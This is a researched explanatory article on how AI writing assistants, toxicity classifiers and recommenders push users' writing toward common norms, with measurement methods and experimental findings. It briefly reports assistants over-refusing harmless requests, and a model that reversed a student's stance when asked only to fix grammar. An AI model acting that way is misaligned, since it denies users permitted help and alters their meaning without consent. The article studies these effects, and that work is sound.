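# AI systems that push their users toward the same style and norms

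## How AI systems come to enforce norms on the people who use them

Much everyday writing now passes through AI systems. Writing assistants such as ChatGPT draft and edit it, moderation tools screen it for abuse, and recommenders determine who sees it and in what order. These systems carry norms, which are standards for how people should write and what they may say. A system enforces a norm whenever it makes one form of expression easier or more rewarded than another, whether by deleting a post or by offering a ready-made sentence that takes less effort to accept than to replace.

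Researchers study two possible consequences when an AI system enforces a norm, spillover and homogenization, though it can do so without causing either. Spillover occurs when users adopt the system's norm in their own behaviour, including what they write when the system is switched off. Homogenization occurs when people's outputs become more alike, whether or not their quality changes.

### One angry post

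A tenant who has had no heating for three weeks drafts a Facebook post complaining about the landlord: "Three weeks no heat. My kid's up coughing all night and this clown won't pick up his phone. I swear I'll kill him." Before posting it, the tenant asks a writing assistant to improve it.

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which only continues text and could continue a rant as readily as calm it. Developers then use preference tuning, in which human or AI raters compare alternative outputs and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The tuned model follows requests and has defaults, which are things it does unless the user asks for something else.

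Such an assistant might return: "We have been without heat for three weeks, and my child has developed a persistent cough. Despite repeated attempts to reach him, our landlord has not responded. I am extremely frustrated." This version corrects the grammar and drops the threat, but it also deletes "clown", spells out the contractions and describes a bad night in something like the language of a medical note. The tenant can refuse all of these changes, but accepting them with a click is easier than restoring the original tone. Predictive text would have applied much the same pressure earlier, by suggesting the next few words while the tenant was still typing.

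If the tenant asks instead for a version that will make the landlord afraid to walk home, the assistant will probably refuse. Assistants also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. An example is declining to help a tenant who writes, "I'm going to destroy him in housing court."

Suppose the tenant ignores the assistant and posts the original. A toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely people are to see a text as abusive or offensive, then screens it. Developers train the classifier on examples that people have labelled, and the platform picks a cut-off. If the post scores above the cut-off, the platform may remove it, send it to a human reviewer, or ask the author to reconsider. "I'll kill him" will score high on its words alone, but it is harder to decide whether it is a threat. In its policy on *Violence and incitement*, Meta, which owns Facebook, counts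 statements of intent, conditional statements and expressions of hope as threats. Meta also acknowledges that people often threaten violence "in non-serious and casual ways" and undertakes to consider context, so the tenant's last sentence could be judged either way.

If the platform decides the sentence was only a figure of speech, the classifier's flag was a false positive, meaning it marked acceptable text as a violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91% in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake by the company's own measure.

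A post that survives then reaches the recommender, which predicts what each user will click, watch or answer and ranks posts accordingly. The recommender can enforce a norm about tone without having a rule about it. If the neighbours reply more to rage than to measured complaint, a recommender built to maximise replies will rank the raw draft above the polished one, and a tenant who tracks replies may write the next post to match. The assistant would then be removing the anger that the recommender favours. Real feeds weigh many signals besides replies, so each feed has to be tested to find out which tone it favours.

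### Norms that companies write down and norms nobody chose

The same edit removed the threat and the word "clown" from the draft, but for different reasons. The ban on threats is a norm that companies mean to enforce. Meta publishes its version, and OpenAI does something similar for its assistants in the Model Spec, which sets out the reasons a model should refuse a request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Because such rules are public, anyone can read and dispute them.

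There is also evidence that rules of this kind protect people from threats and harassment. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta loosened its moderation. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that politics became angrier over the same period, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in threats.

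AI systems can push users toward a style that nobody seems to have chosen. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources. He gave each model three different instructions and compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 features of style. When he asked for an improved version, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by two-thirds. The results were almost the same when he asked the models only to "rewrite" the stories. Asking them to preserve the author's voice cut the average size of the change by 32%. It seems unlikely that three rival companies each decided to make people's personal stories more formal.

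*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) attributes these norms partly to prediction itself, which favours likely continuations over unusual ones, and partly to preference tuning, which further reduces stylistic variety. The explanation from prediction seems incomplete, because a model that produced words at exactly the rates found in its training text would use rare phrasings as often as people do. Something must push the output toward common phrasings. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes how models amplify the dominant patterns in their data, and how companies then deliberately push them toward behaviour the companies consider safe and desirable, which has unintended side effects.

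Side effects blur the line between chosen and unchosen norms, as the neutral tone shows. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among its rules, and OpenAI describes a default conversational style that is warm, empathetic and helpful. Both are sensible for an assistant answering a question about rent control. If the same manner appears in a complaint the assistant helps a tenant write, the company chose the norm, but probably not for that use.

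### Effects on the text and effects on the writer

Everything that has happened to the tenant's draft so far is a direct effect, a change in a text that the system touched. Direct effects are the easier kind to show, and they can reach past tone into meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, at random, access to an assistant. Heavy use of the assistant went with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. (Participants decided for themselves how heavily to use it, so some of that gap may reflect people who had little to say in the first place.)

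The second part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with revisions that three language models made from the same expert feedback. The models made large changes that went in one direction, while the students made small changes that went in many. In one case, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to edit the grammar reversed the comparison and removed the word "perhaps".

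Spillover is a stronger claim, because it concerns how people write when they are not using an assistant. Axios reports in *AI is changing how we write and speak* that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,249 hours of recorded content and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in everyday conversation. Dehghani told Axios that even people who do not use AI begin to write like it, because they get used to its predictable form and come to associate it with influential writing. A plausible mechanism is that people match the tone of whoever they are corresponding with, so, as Sourati and colleagues point out, someone who only reads AI text can pick up its style.

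This influence may not carry over to what people write without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the share of machine-generated text was 22 percentage points higher in essays by students with access to AI than in the control group's. In a second session, without AI, the difference disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that a single assisted essay has a lasting effect on a student's writing. Slow drift over months remains possible, because the students had only one assisted session and a detector of machine-written text may miss a borrowed phrase or two.

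Where spillover does occur, it can create a feedback loop. Developers train new models partly on recent text, so if people have begun to write like the old models, the new ones learn from writing that the old ones shaped. Recommenders have a shorter loop, since they learn from clicks on posts that they put at the top.

### Why better texts can be more alike

Individual diversity is how varied one person's writing or consumption is, and collective diversity is how varied a whole population's is. The two can move in opposite directions. If an assistant gives every tenant in a city the same five new ways to open a complaint, each tenant has a wider range to choose from, but the city's complaints become more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses "homogenization" in the collective sense, to mean reduced diversity across users' outputs in their claims, examples or phrasing.

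In the best-known study in this area, Doshi and Hauser gave story writers access to model-generated ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that individual stories got better and also became more similar to one another. A toy calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose three tenants' posts score 1, 5 and 9 on a formality scale from 0 to 10, and readers like posts best at 7. If an assistant moves each post halfway to 7, the scores become 4, 6 and 8. Every post is now closer to what readers like, and the average gap between two posts has fallen from 5.3 to 2.7.

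If an assistant moves each text a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward a common target $t$, a text at $x$ ends up at $x + \lambda(t - x)$, and the gap between any two texts shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times its original size. The shrinkage is the same however good the target is. If the assistant instead added one point of formality to every text, all the texts would change but the gaps between them would stay the same. A norm can therefore change everyone's writing without making it more alike, so a tester has to check for the shift and the shrinkage separately.

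Van Nuenen measured both the change in style and the convergence between texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average shift in style had an effect size of 1.29, where 0.8 counts as large. The convergence was much smaller, with the spread of the texts around their common centre falling by 9%, an effect size of 0.36. Contractions became much rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in recollections that were formal to begin with, which suggests that the texts were moving toward a shared target.

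Variety within a text is a poor guide to variety between people. In the same study, one standard measure of vocabulary diversity rose by about half within each story, even as the stories became more alike. In scientific prose, by contrast, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a narrower range of words in passages that a model had improved, yet readers in a small pilot judged those passages more understandable and more exciting. Each author has good reason to accept such edits, and the sameness shows only when someone reads many of the texts together.

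How often homogenization appears is less settled than the toy calculation suggests. In the student experiment, essays written with AI access were better by about a third of a standard deviation and showed no homogenization. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays across five conditions and found higher quality throughout. It also found that some aspects of structure became more uniform, while others, including the number of perspectives in an essay, became more varied.

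### How many people this reaches

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. For feeds and moderation, Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps each day. However, that figure includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where much of the traffic is private messages that no feed ranks.

The tenant's request is ordinary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing dominates work-related use. According to National Review's account of the paper, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and in about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied. Writing was still among the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Using AI for social media posts is less common. In a 2025 Brookings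 survey cited by Axios, 16% of individuals said they used language models for communication or social media. Because so many people use the same few models, a slight bias in one model's defaults can reach more writers than a style guide does.

### The order of work

Someone responsible for a deployed system should first measure whether users' writing has grown more alike or has changed without converging, and whether the change appears only in text written with the system's help or also in what they write without it.

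The next step is to find the cause, which may lie in the training data, the preference tuning, a written rule, the interface or the way users phrase their requests. A team that guesses may retrain the model when it should have changed the prompt. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, a more specific prompt to the same model turned homogenization into diversification on one measure, depth of argument.

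The next step is to judge whether the pressure is justified. A ban on threats protects the landlord. Smoothing the tenant's prose unasked, for the tenant's own benefit, looks more like paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good without their consent. Some writers would also say the loss of variety harms everyone else. Redesign comes last because a justified pressure may not need it. If the pressure is unjustified, it needs to be changed at the point where it arises. For the tenant, the assistant might remove the death threat but keep the word "clown".

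## Choosing what to measure and how

Suppose a tenants' union gives its members a writing assistant, and the union's staff begin to feel that every complaint sounds the same. To check, they have to choose which feature of the complaints to measure, whose complaints to compare and what to compare them with, and each choice can change the answer.

### What might converge

Texts can become more alike in vocabulary, style, ideas or stance while staying varied in the others, so measuring only one may give a misleading picture of the rest. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. He measured how alike the entries in each contest were in their literal text and, separately, in their approach to the problem. After ChatGPT's release, the text grew steadily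 more alike, but he found no significant change in the trend for approach. In contests with more signs of AI use, approaches were also slightly more alike, by about half as much as the text.

Burtch first checked that his two measures captured different things. He built test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The text measure placed programs with the same naming style close together, while the approach measure did this for programs with the same method. The union could run the same check on prose by writing a few complaints that make one point in different words and a few that make different points in similar words.

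For vocabulary, the simplest measure counts repeated phrases. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The tester pools all the texts in a group and computes

$$\text{distinct}_n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The ratio is 1 if no phrase recurs, and it falls as more phrases are repeated, within a text or across texts. It also falls as the pool of text grows, so the groups being compared need similar amounts of text. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write short argumentative essays, some alone, some with the base model GPT-3 and some with InstructGPT, a preference-tuned model. The single-word ratio barely differed, at 0.119 in the unaided essays and 0.115 with InstructGPT. Longer sequences can reveal borrowing that single-word counts don't show,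 and the five-word ratio fell from 0.991 to 0.977, which means repeats rose from 0.9% to 2.3% of all five-word sequences.

The toolkit in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) includes a quicker check for repetition. The tester compresses all the texts into one file and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. If the tester first replaces each word with its part of speech, the ratio measures repetition in sentence patterns.

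For style, the tester can score each text on a feature such as sentence complexity and compare the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Suppose four drafts have complexity scores of 4, 8, 12 and 16 before editing and 7, 9, 11 and 13 after. The mean is 10 both times, so the average shows no effect, even though every score has moved halfway to the mean. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 20 to 5 because halving each distance divides its square by four.

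Measured effects are smaller than that. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish people's texts and found that the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Moving every text 11% to 29% of the way to the mean would produce the same reduction.

For ideas, most researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is

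$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual measure of homogenization is the average over every pair of texts in the group:

$$H = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

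Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three complaints have the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). The cosine is 0.6 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C, so the average is 0.47. The assistant then rewrites only A, changing its embedding to (0.8, 0.6). The three cosines are now 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.79.

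Embeddings capture meaning only roughly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning and in form. The cosine similarity between embeddings of whole answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings of form. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. Raters gave one pair with a cosine of 0.85 only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Whole-text cosine similarity is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has made its users' writing styles more alike.

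If the tester can sort texts into categories, such as what each tenant demands, there is a measure that is easier to interpret. The effective number of categories is the exponential of the entropy:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts in category $i$. If complaints divide equally among demands for repairs, a rent cut, compensation and an apology, $D$ is 4. If 70% demand repairs and 10% demand each of the others, $D$ falls to about 2.6, although all four demands still occur. Ecologists use the same formula to count species. Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) why entropy alone is misleading: in base two it is 3 for eight equally common species and 4 for sixteen, so doubling the diversity raises entropy by only a third.

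Stance needs a separate measure, because two texts can share most of their words and take opposite sides. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the model that reversed a student's verdict on self-driving cars may have changed very few phrases. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes measures that estimate how many different opinions a set of texts contains. They use natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. For a few hundred complaints, having people label the stance of each one and then computing the effective number of stances is probably more reliable.

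### Whose writing to compare

The union could follow one member over time, compare members with each other, or compare groups of members. Jost's effective numbers connect the first two. Let alpha be the effective number of topics for a typical person (computed by averaging people's entropies before taking the exponential) and gamma the effective number for everyone's writing pooled together. Then

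$$\alpha \times \beta = \gamma$$

and beta measures how much people differ. If everyone has equal weight, it runs from 1, when all of them write about the same things in the same proportions, up to the number of people, when none of them overlap.

Suppose two tenants each divide their writing equally among four topics, with none in common. Alpha is 4, gamma is 8 and beta is 2. A year later, both divide their writing equally among the same six topics, so alpha and gamma are both 6 and beta is 1. Individual diversity (alpha) has risen while collective diversity (gamma) has fallen. Researchers who study recommenders call this pattern the diversity paradox.

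Differences between groups can vanish while people within each group stay as varied as before. In the complexity example, suppose the scores of 4 and 8 came from younger tenants and those of 12 and 16 from older ones. If editing moved both pairs to 8 and 12, the gap between the group averages would shrink from 8 to 0. The two people in each group would still be 4 points apart, so a tester who looked only within groups would miss the change.

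Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found something similar in two Reddit forums where people ask conservatives and liberals questions. In one forum, the squared distance between the average embeddings of left-leaning and right-leaning commenters fell by 88% between 2019 and 2022. ChatGPT could not have caused this convergence, which stopped before ChatGPT was released.

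It also helps to know how much one person's texts differ from each other. Qiu and colleagues compared models by computing

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

where the three distances are between unrelated texts, between answers from different models to the same prompt, and between answers from the same model to the same prompt. The formula would work equally well for people. At $N = 1$ they differ from each other no more than each differs from themselves, and at $N = 0$ they are as different as unrelated texts. Across 18 models, $N$ was 0.91 for embeddings but only 0.34 for a measure of shared phrases, so the models were giving similar content in different words.

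### Whether the writer is still recognisable

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measure the effect on the individual more directly. They ask whether a program can still tell who wrote a message after an assistant has rewritten it. A person's idiolect is the set of habits, such as favourite words, sentence rhythm and punctuation, that distinguishes their writing from other people's. The Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER) is the loss in the program's accuracy, in percentage points:

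$$\text{IER} = \text{accuracy on original messages} - \text{accuracy on rewritten messages}$$

Malik and Awan gave the program samples of each author's original writing and held back other messages for testing. They then had a small open model rewrite the test messages for clarity and professionalism. The original texts all predate modern generative AI. The main results use LUAR, a neural network designed to recognise authors.

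| Kind of writing | Authors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | IER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Work email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 (not significant) |

The news articles show how much the result depends on the program. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could still identify them by topic after their style changed. A simpler program based on patterns of letters and words lost 10 points on the same articles.

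Two commercial assistants, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, caused losses of 52 to 61 points on the blogs and email. Most of the loss remained when the assistant was asked to preserve the author's voice. An ordinary grammar corrector caused a loss of only 15 points, so most of the loss comes from rewriting rather than correcting mistakes. With 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify the author every time, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off near 50% however many the program had.

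The email figure is somewhat too high, because part of the program's success came from names in signatures. When Malik and Awan removed the names and quoted text, the loss was 39 points. They also tested software rather than human readers, so a friend might still recognise the tenant.

A high IER does not prove homogenization. The program was trained on original messages, so it could also fail if the assistant shifted every tenant's style equally. Retraining the program on rewritten messages would distinguish the two cases. Malik and Awan report that rewritten texts became harder to tell apart, which suggests that at least some of the loss comes from convergence.

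### What to compare it with

The union could compare assisted complaints with complaints written without any tool, with the same members' earlier complaints, or with complaints written using a different tool. Comparing tools helps show whether an effect comes from one tool or from AI help in general. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both models, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text, but only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. Comparing only those essays with unaided writing would have suggested that AI help in general makes writing more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* also varies the tool, comparing no AI, one general assistant and a pair of assistants with specialised roles.

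Padmakumar and He ran a randomized trial, in which chance decides who writes with which tool, or on which topic. This is the best way to show that a tool causes a difference, because nothing else should differ systematically between the conditions, but the result holds only for the people, task and period the trial covers. Comparisons between pairs of essays are not independent evidence, because one unusual essay in a hundred affects 99 of the 4,950 pairs. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the condition labels among the essays many times and checking how often a difference as large as the real one appears by chance.

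Counterfactual rewriting needs no participants. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT and had three models polish them. The author, topic and date of each text stay the same, so any change must come from the model. However, no writer could reject an edit, so the method shows what an assistant would do to people's writing if they accepted everything, which probably overstates its effect in practice.

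When a tool is already in use, the tester can compare people who adopted it with similar people who did not, or follow a matched cohort of the same people before and after the change. Following the same people avoids mistaking the arrival of newcomers who write differently for an effect of the tool. Burtch repeated his analysis on contestants who had entered before ChatGPT's release, comparing each with their own earlier entries. Their text still became more similar to their rivals' text, but their approach again did not. These veterans may have changed for other reasons, such as new public templates, and adopters may differ from non-adopters in ways nobody recorded.

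A before-and-after series can cover far more people than a trial. It can show that a population's writing changed, and when, but it gives only weak evidence about why. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in writing complexity from 2018 in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but it had already been falling in the abstracts, and in local news the estimated share of AI-written text did not predict the changes. Their rewriting experiment makes the series more convincing by showing that models can produce this kind of decline, but it does not show how much of the actual decline they caused.

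Analysts usually extend the trend from before the release and test whether the later months depart from it. This test can produce too many false positives. When Liu and Shu applied it to simulated series in which nothing happened, 10% to 15% of them showed a significant break, instead of the expected 5%.

### How measurements go wrong

Liu and Shu re-examined a result from Liu's earlier study, which had found that conservative Reddit users became more alike after ChatGPT's release while liberals changed much less. In one forum, the average conservative comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. Comment length strongly affects the similarity measure. When Liu and Shu cut the same set of long comments to 10 words each, the average cosine similarity was 0.904, and when they cut them to 150 words it was 0.968, a difference eight times the size of the reported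 effect.

They then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any information about who wrote it or when. Length alone reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared comments only with others of similar length, the difference was no longer significant. The original study had confirmed its result with several designs, including matching, but every design used the same faulty measure, so their agreement added little support for the result.

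The embedding model was part of the problem. DeBERTa, the model in the original study, gave random pairs of comments an average cosine of 0.92, while a model trained to compare sentences gave them 0.11. Testers therefore need to know the typical cosine for unrelated texts before they can interpret a value like 0.9. Switching models doesn't fully solve the problem, because another model trained to compare sentences was also sensitive to length.

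*SPA* (2026) handles length more bluntly by discarding texts under 100 words and cutting the rest to 100. That is adequate for counting phrases, but it could remove the demand at the end of a complaint. Malik and Awan avoided cutting messages because assistants partly reconstruct incomplete ones. Testers who do cut texts should do so after the assistant has rewritten them.

Some corrections introduce errors. Researchers often subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the results to equal length. Liu and Shu tried this on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. AI-assisted stories were more alike than unassisted ones under all three embedding models, but the correction made them appear less alike under all three. The uncorrected result held even with DeBERTa, because a randomized trial leaves fewer other differences for a poor measure to pick up.

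Studies that compare time periods have less protection against this error. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenization and judged that 6 of the 12 that compared periods, including one on college admissions essays, faced at least a medium risk of it. These ratings describe exposure to the error, so the studies' results may still be right.

Changes in topic can mislead in the same way. In a cold week many tenants complain about heating, so their complaints become more alike whether or not anyone uses an assistant. Liu and Shu looked at 30 political events and found that comments in different threads became more similar in the week of an event and the week after, but comments replying to the same post did not. Comparing complaints about the same problem removes most of this effect.

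Varied wording can hide identical ideas. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked models for metaphors about time and kept getting rivers, described in different words. A phrase count would treat those answers as diverse. To compare ideas rather than wording, Padmakumar and He had a model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then grouped points that were nearly the same and counted the groups. Essays written with InstructGPT had the smallest share of distinct points. The main version of this test grouped points by shared words, so it could miss a paraphrase, and a tester should read a sample of the groups to check for this.

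The last mistake is to count similar responses as a fault when only one answer is right. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by which differences between responses a user would find meaningful.

| Type of request | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
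| Random choice | Roll of an imaginary die | Different options |
| Problem with one solution | Number of divisors of 196 | Different methods |
| Problem with many solutions | Design of a comfortable, low-energy room | Different methods or solutions |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Tone, genre, structure and similar elements |
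| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

They tested the scheme by asking people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Language models that judged the same pairs using the definition for each type correlated with the majority view at 0.90 to 0.94. Embeddings reached 0.78 overall, but only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer, where a change of wording makes no difference to the user. The study included only 22 people and 105 pairs, and it left out mathematical problems.

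Ignoring the type of request can lead to wrong answers. When the researchers used general methods to make models' answers more diverse, the models gave an average of two different answers to questions with one correct answer, so at least one had to be wrong. A tenant's complaint mixes several types of request, so the union would have to score its parts separately. If the law gives a landlord 14 days to repair the heating, every complaint should give the same deadline, and the union should test only the rest of the letter for homogenization.

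## Testing a writing assistant by experiment

The tenants' union could give its assistant to half its members, chosen at random, and compare the complaints the two halves write. Researchers have run many similar experiments on essays, stories and lists of ideas. Most found that assisted work is more alike than unassisted work, but the effect is usually modest. It depends on how people use the assistant and on what they would have done without it.

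### The early experiments

In early work on predictive text, Arnold and colleagues found that single-word suggestions made typing more efficient but did not inspire writers, while longer suggestions could inspire writers but also distract them (summarised in Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*). A suggestion long enough to inspire one writer can also give the same idea to everyone else who sees it.

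Padmakumar and He compared writing suggestions from the base model GPT-3 with those from the preference-tuned InstructGPT. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, one alone and one with each model. Pressing Tab brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per assisted essay but could reject them all. The sessions produced 100 essays per condition.

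Padmakumar and He scored from 0 to 1 how much the key points of essays on the same topic overlapped in wording. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant.

The software had logged every keystroke, so the researchers could separate what the writers typed from what the model supplied. The extra similarity came directly from InstructGPT's suggestions, which were less varied than GPT-3's, a common result of preference tuning. The writers' own sentences were as varied as before, with no sign that the model's habits had spread to them.

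Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested AI help with ideas rather than wording. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

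Access to five ideas raised ratings of a story's novelty by 8.1% and of its usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable it was, by 9.0%. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, and it brought them level with the high scorers. The stories also became more similar to one another. Their embedding similarity, on a 100-point scale, rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five, about a tenth of the range of scores among unassisted stories.

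Offering writers more ideas did little to restore variety. Those allowed up to five asked for 2.6 on average, and in both groups the finished stories were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unassisted stories were.

### Whose style moves

If everyone moves toward the same style and norms, the people who start furthest from them could lose the most. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants, all writing in English. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

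Indians and Americans both worked faster with suggestions. Average time per task fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions was not significant.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions (25% of those shown in an average task, against 19% for Americans) and wrote fewer words per second for each one accepted. The second measure seems unfair to Indians because it divides a person's whole writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions accepted. It therefore tends to fall for anyone who accepts more. Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 64% of tasks, against 59% for Americans, which is better evidence that the suggestions suited them less.

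The results for style are stronger. The average cosine similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's style had changed more, the researchers compared each nationality's assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. Indians had moved toward Americans' unassisted style (an effect size of 0.22) more than Americans had moved toward Indians' (0.12). Both effects are small, and the significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though the pairs shared essays, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

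A second test used a program trained to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted essays to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the program had lost most of its ability to tell the two groups apart. Better grammar does not seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

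The content of the essays also shifted. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with the assistant tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival. Three of the 36 assisted Indians chose sushi and none of the 24 unassisted ones did, but these numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

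### What happens to the writer's opinion

A change of style may matter less to a writer than a change of opinion. In a trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, an assistant, GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

Of the 55 people who used the model, 28 had it write less than 40% of their text. Twelve of those 28 had it write none and asked it for information or advice instead. The other 27, the heavy users, had it generate much or most of the essay.

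GPT-4o then classified each essay as for the proposition, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. A rise from 30% to 51%, for example, would be a relative increase of about this size.

People chose how heavily to use the model, so this comparison is not randomized. Suppose the model had no effect on anyone's opinion, and 30 people in every 100 were undecided and would write a neutral essay with or without it. People with nothing to argue might well let the model write the essay. If 50 of the 100 became heavy users, including 25 of the undecided, half the heavy users' essays would be neutral, compared with a tenth of the other users' essays, and the model would wrongly appear to be the cause.

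But in that case, only 5 of the 50 light users would write neutral essays, far fewer than in the group without a model. A tester can therefore look for a shortage of neutral essays among light users as a sign of self-selection. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not is even safer, because only access was assigned at random.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did. Self-selection is a less likely explanation for these ratings, because heavy users were judging text that a model had largely written. They were still just as satisfied with their essays and reported struggling just as much. Light users gave ratings similar to those of people without a model. When the researchers mapped the essays' embeddings, light users' essays were spread out in much the same way as unassisted ones, while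 heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a region with no unassisted essays.

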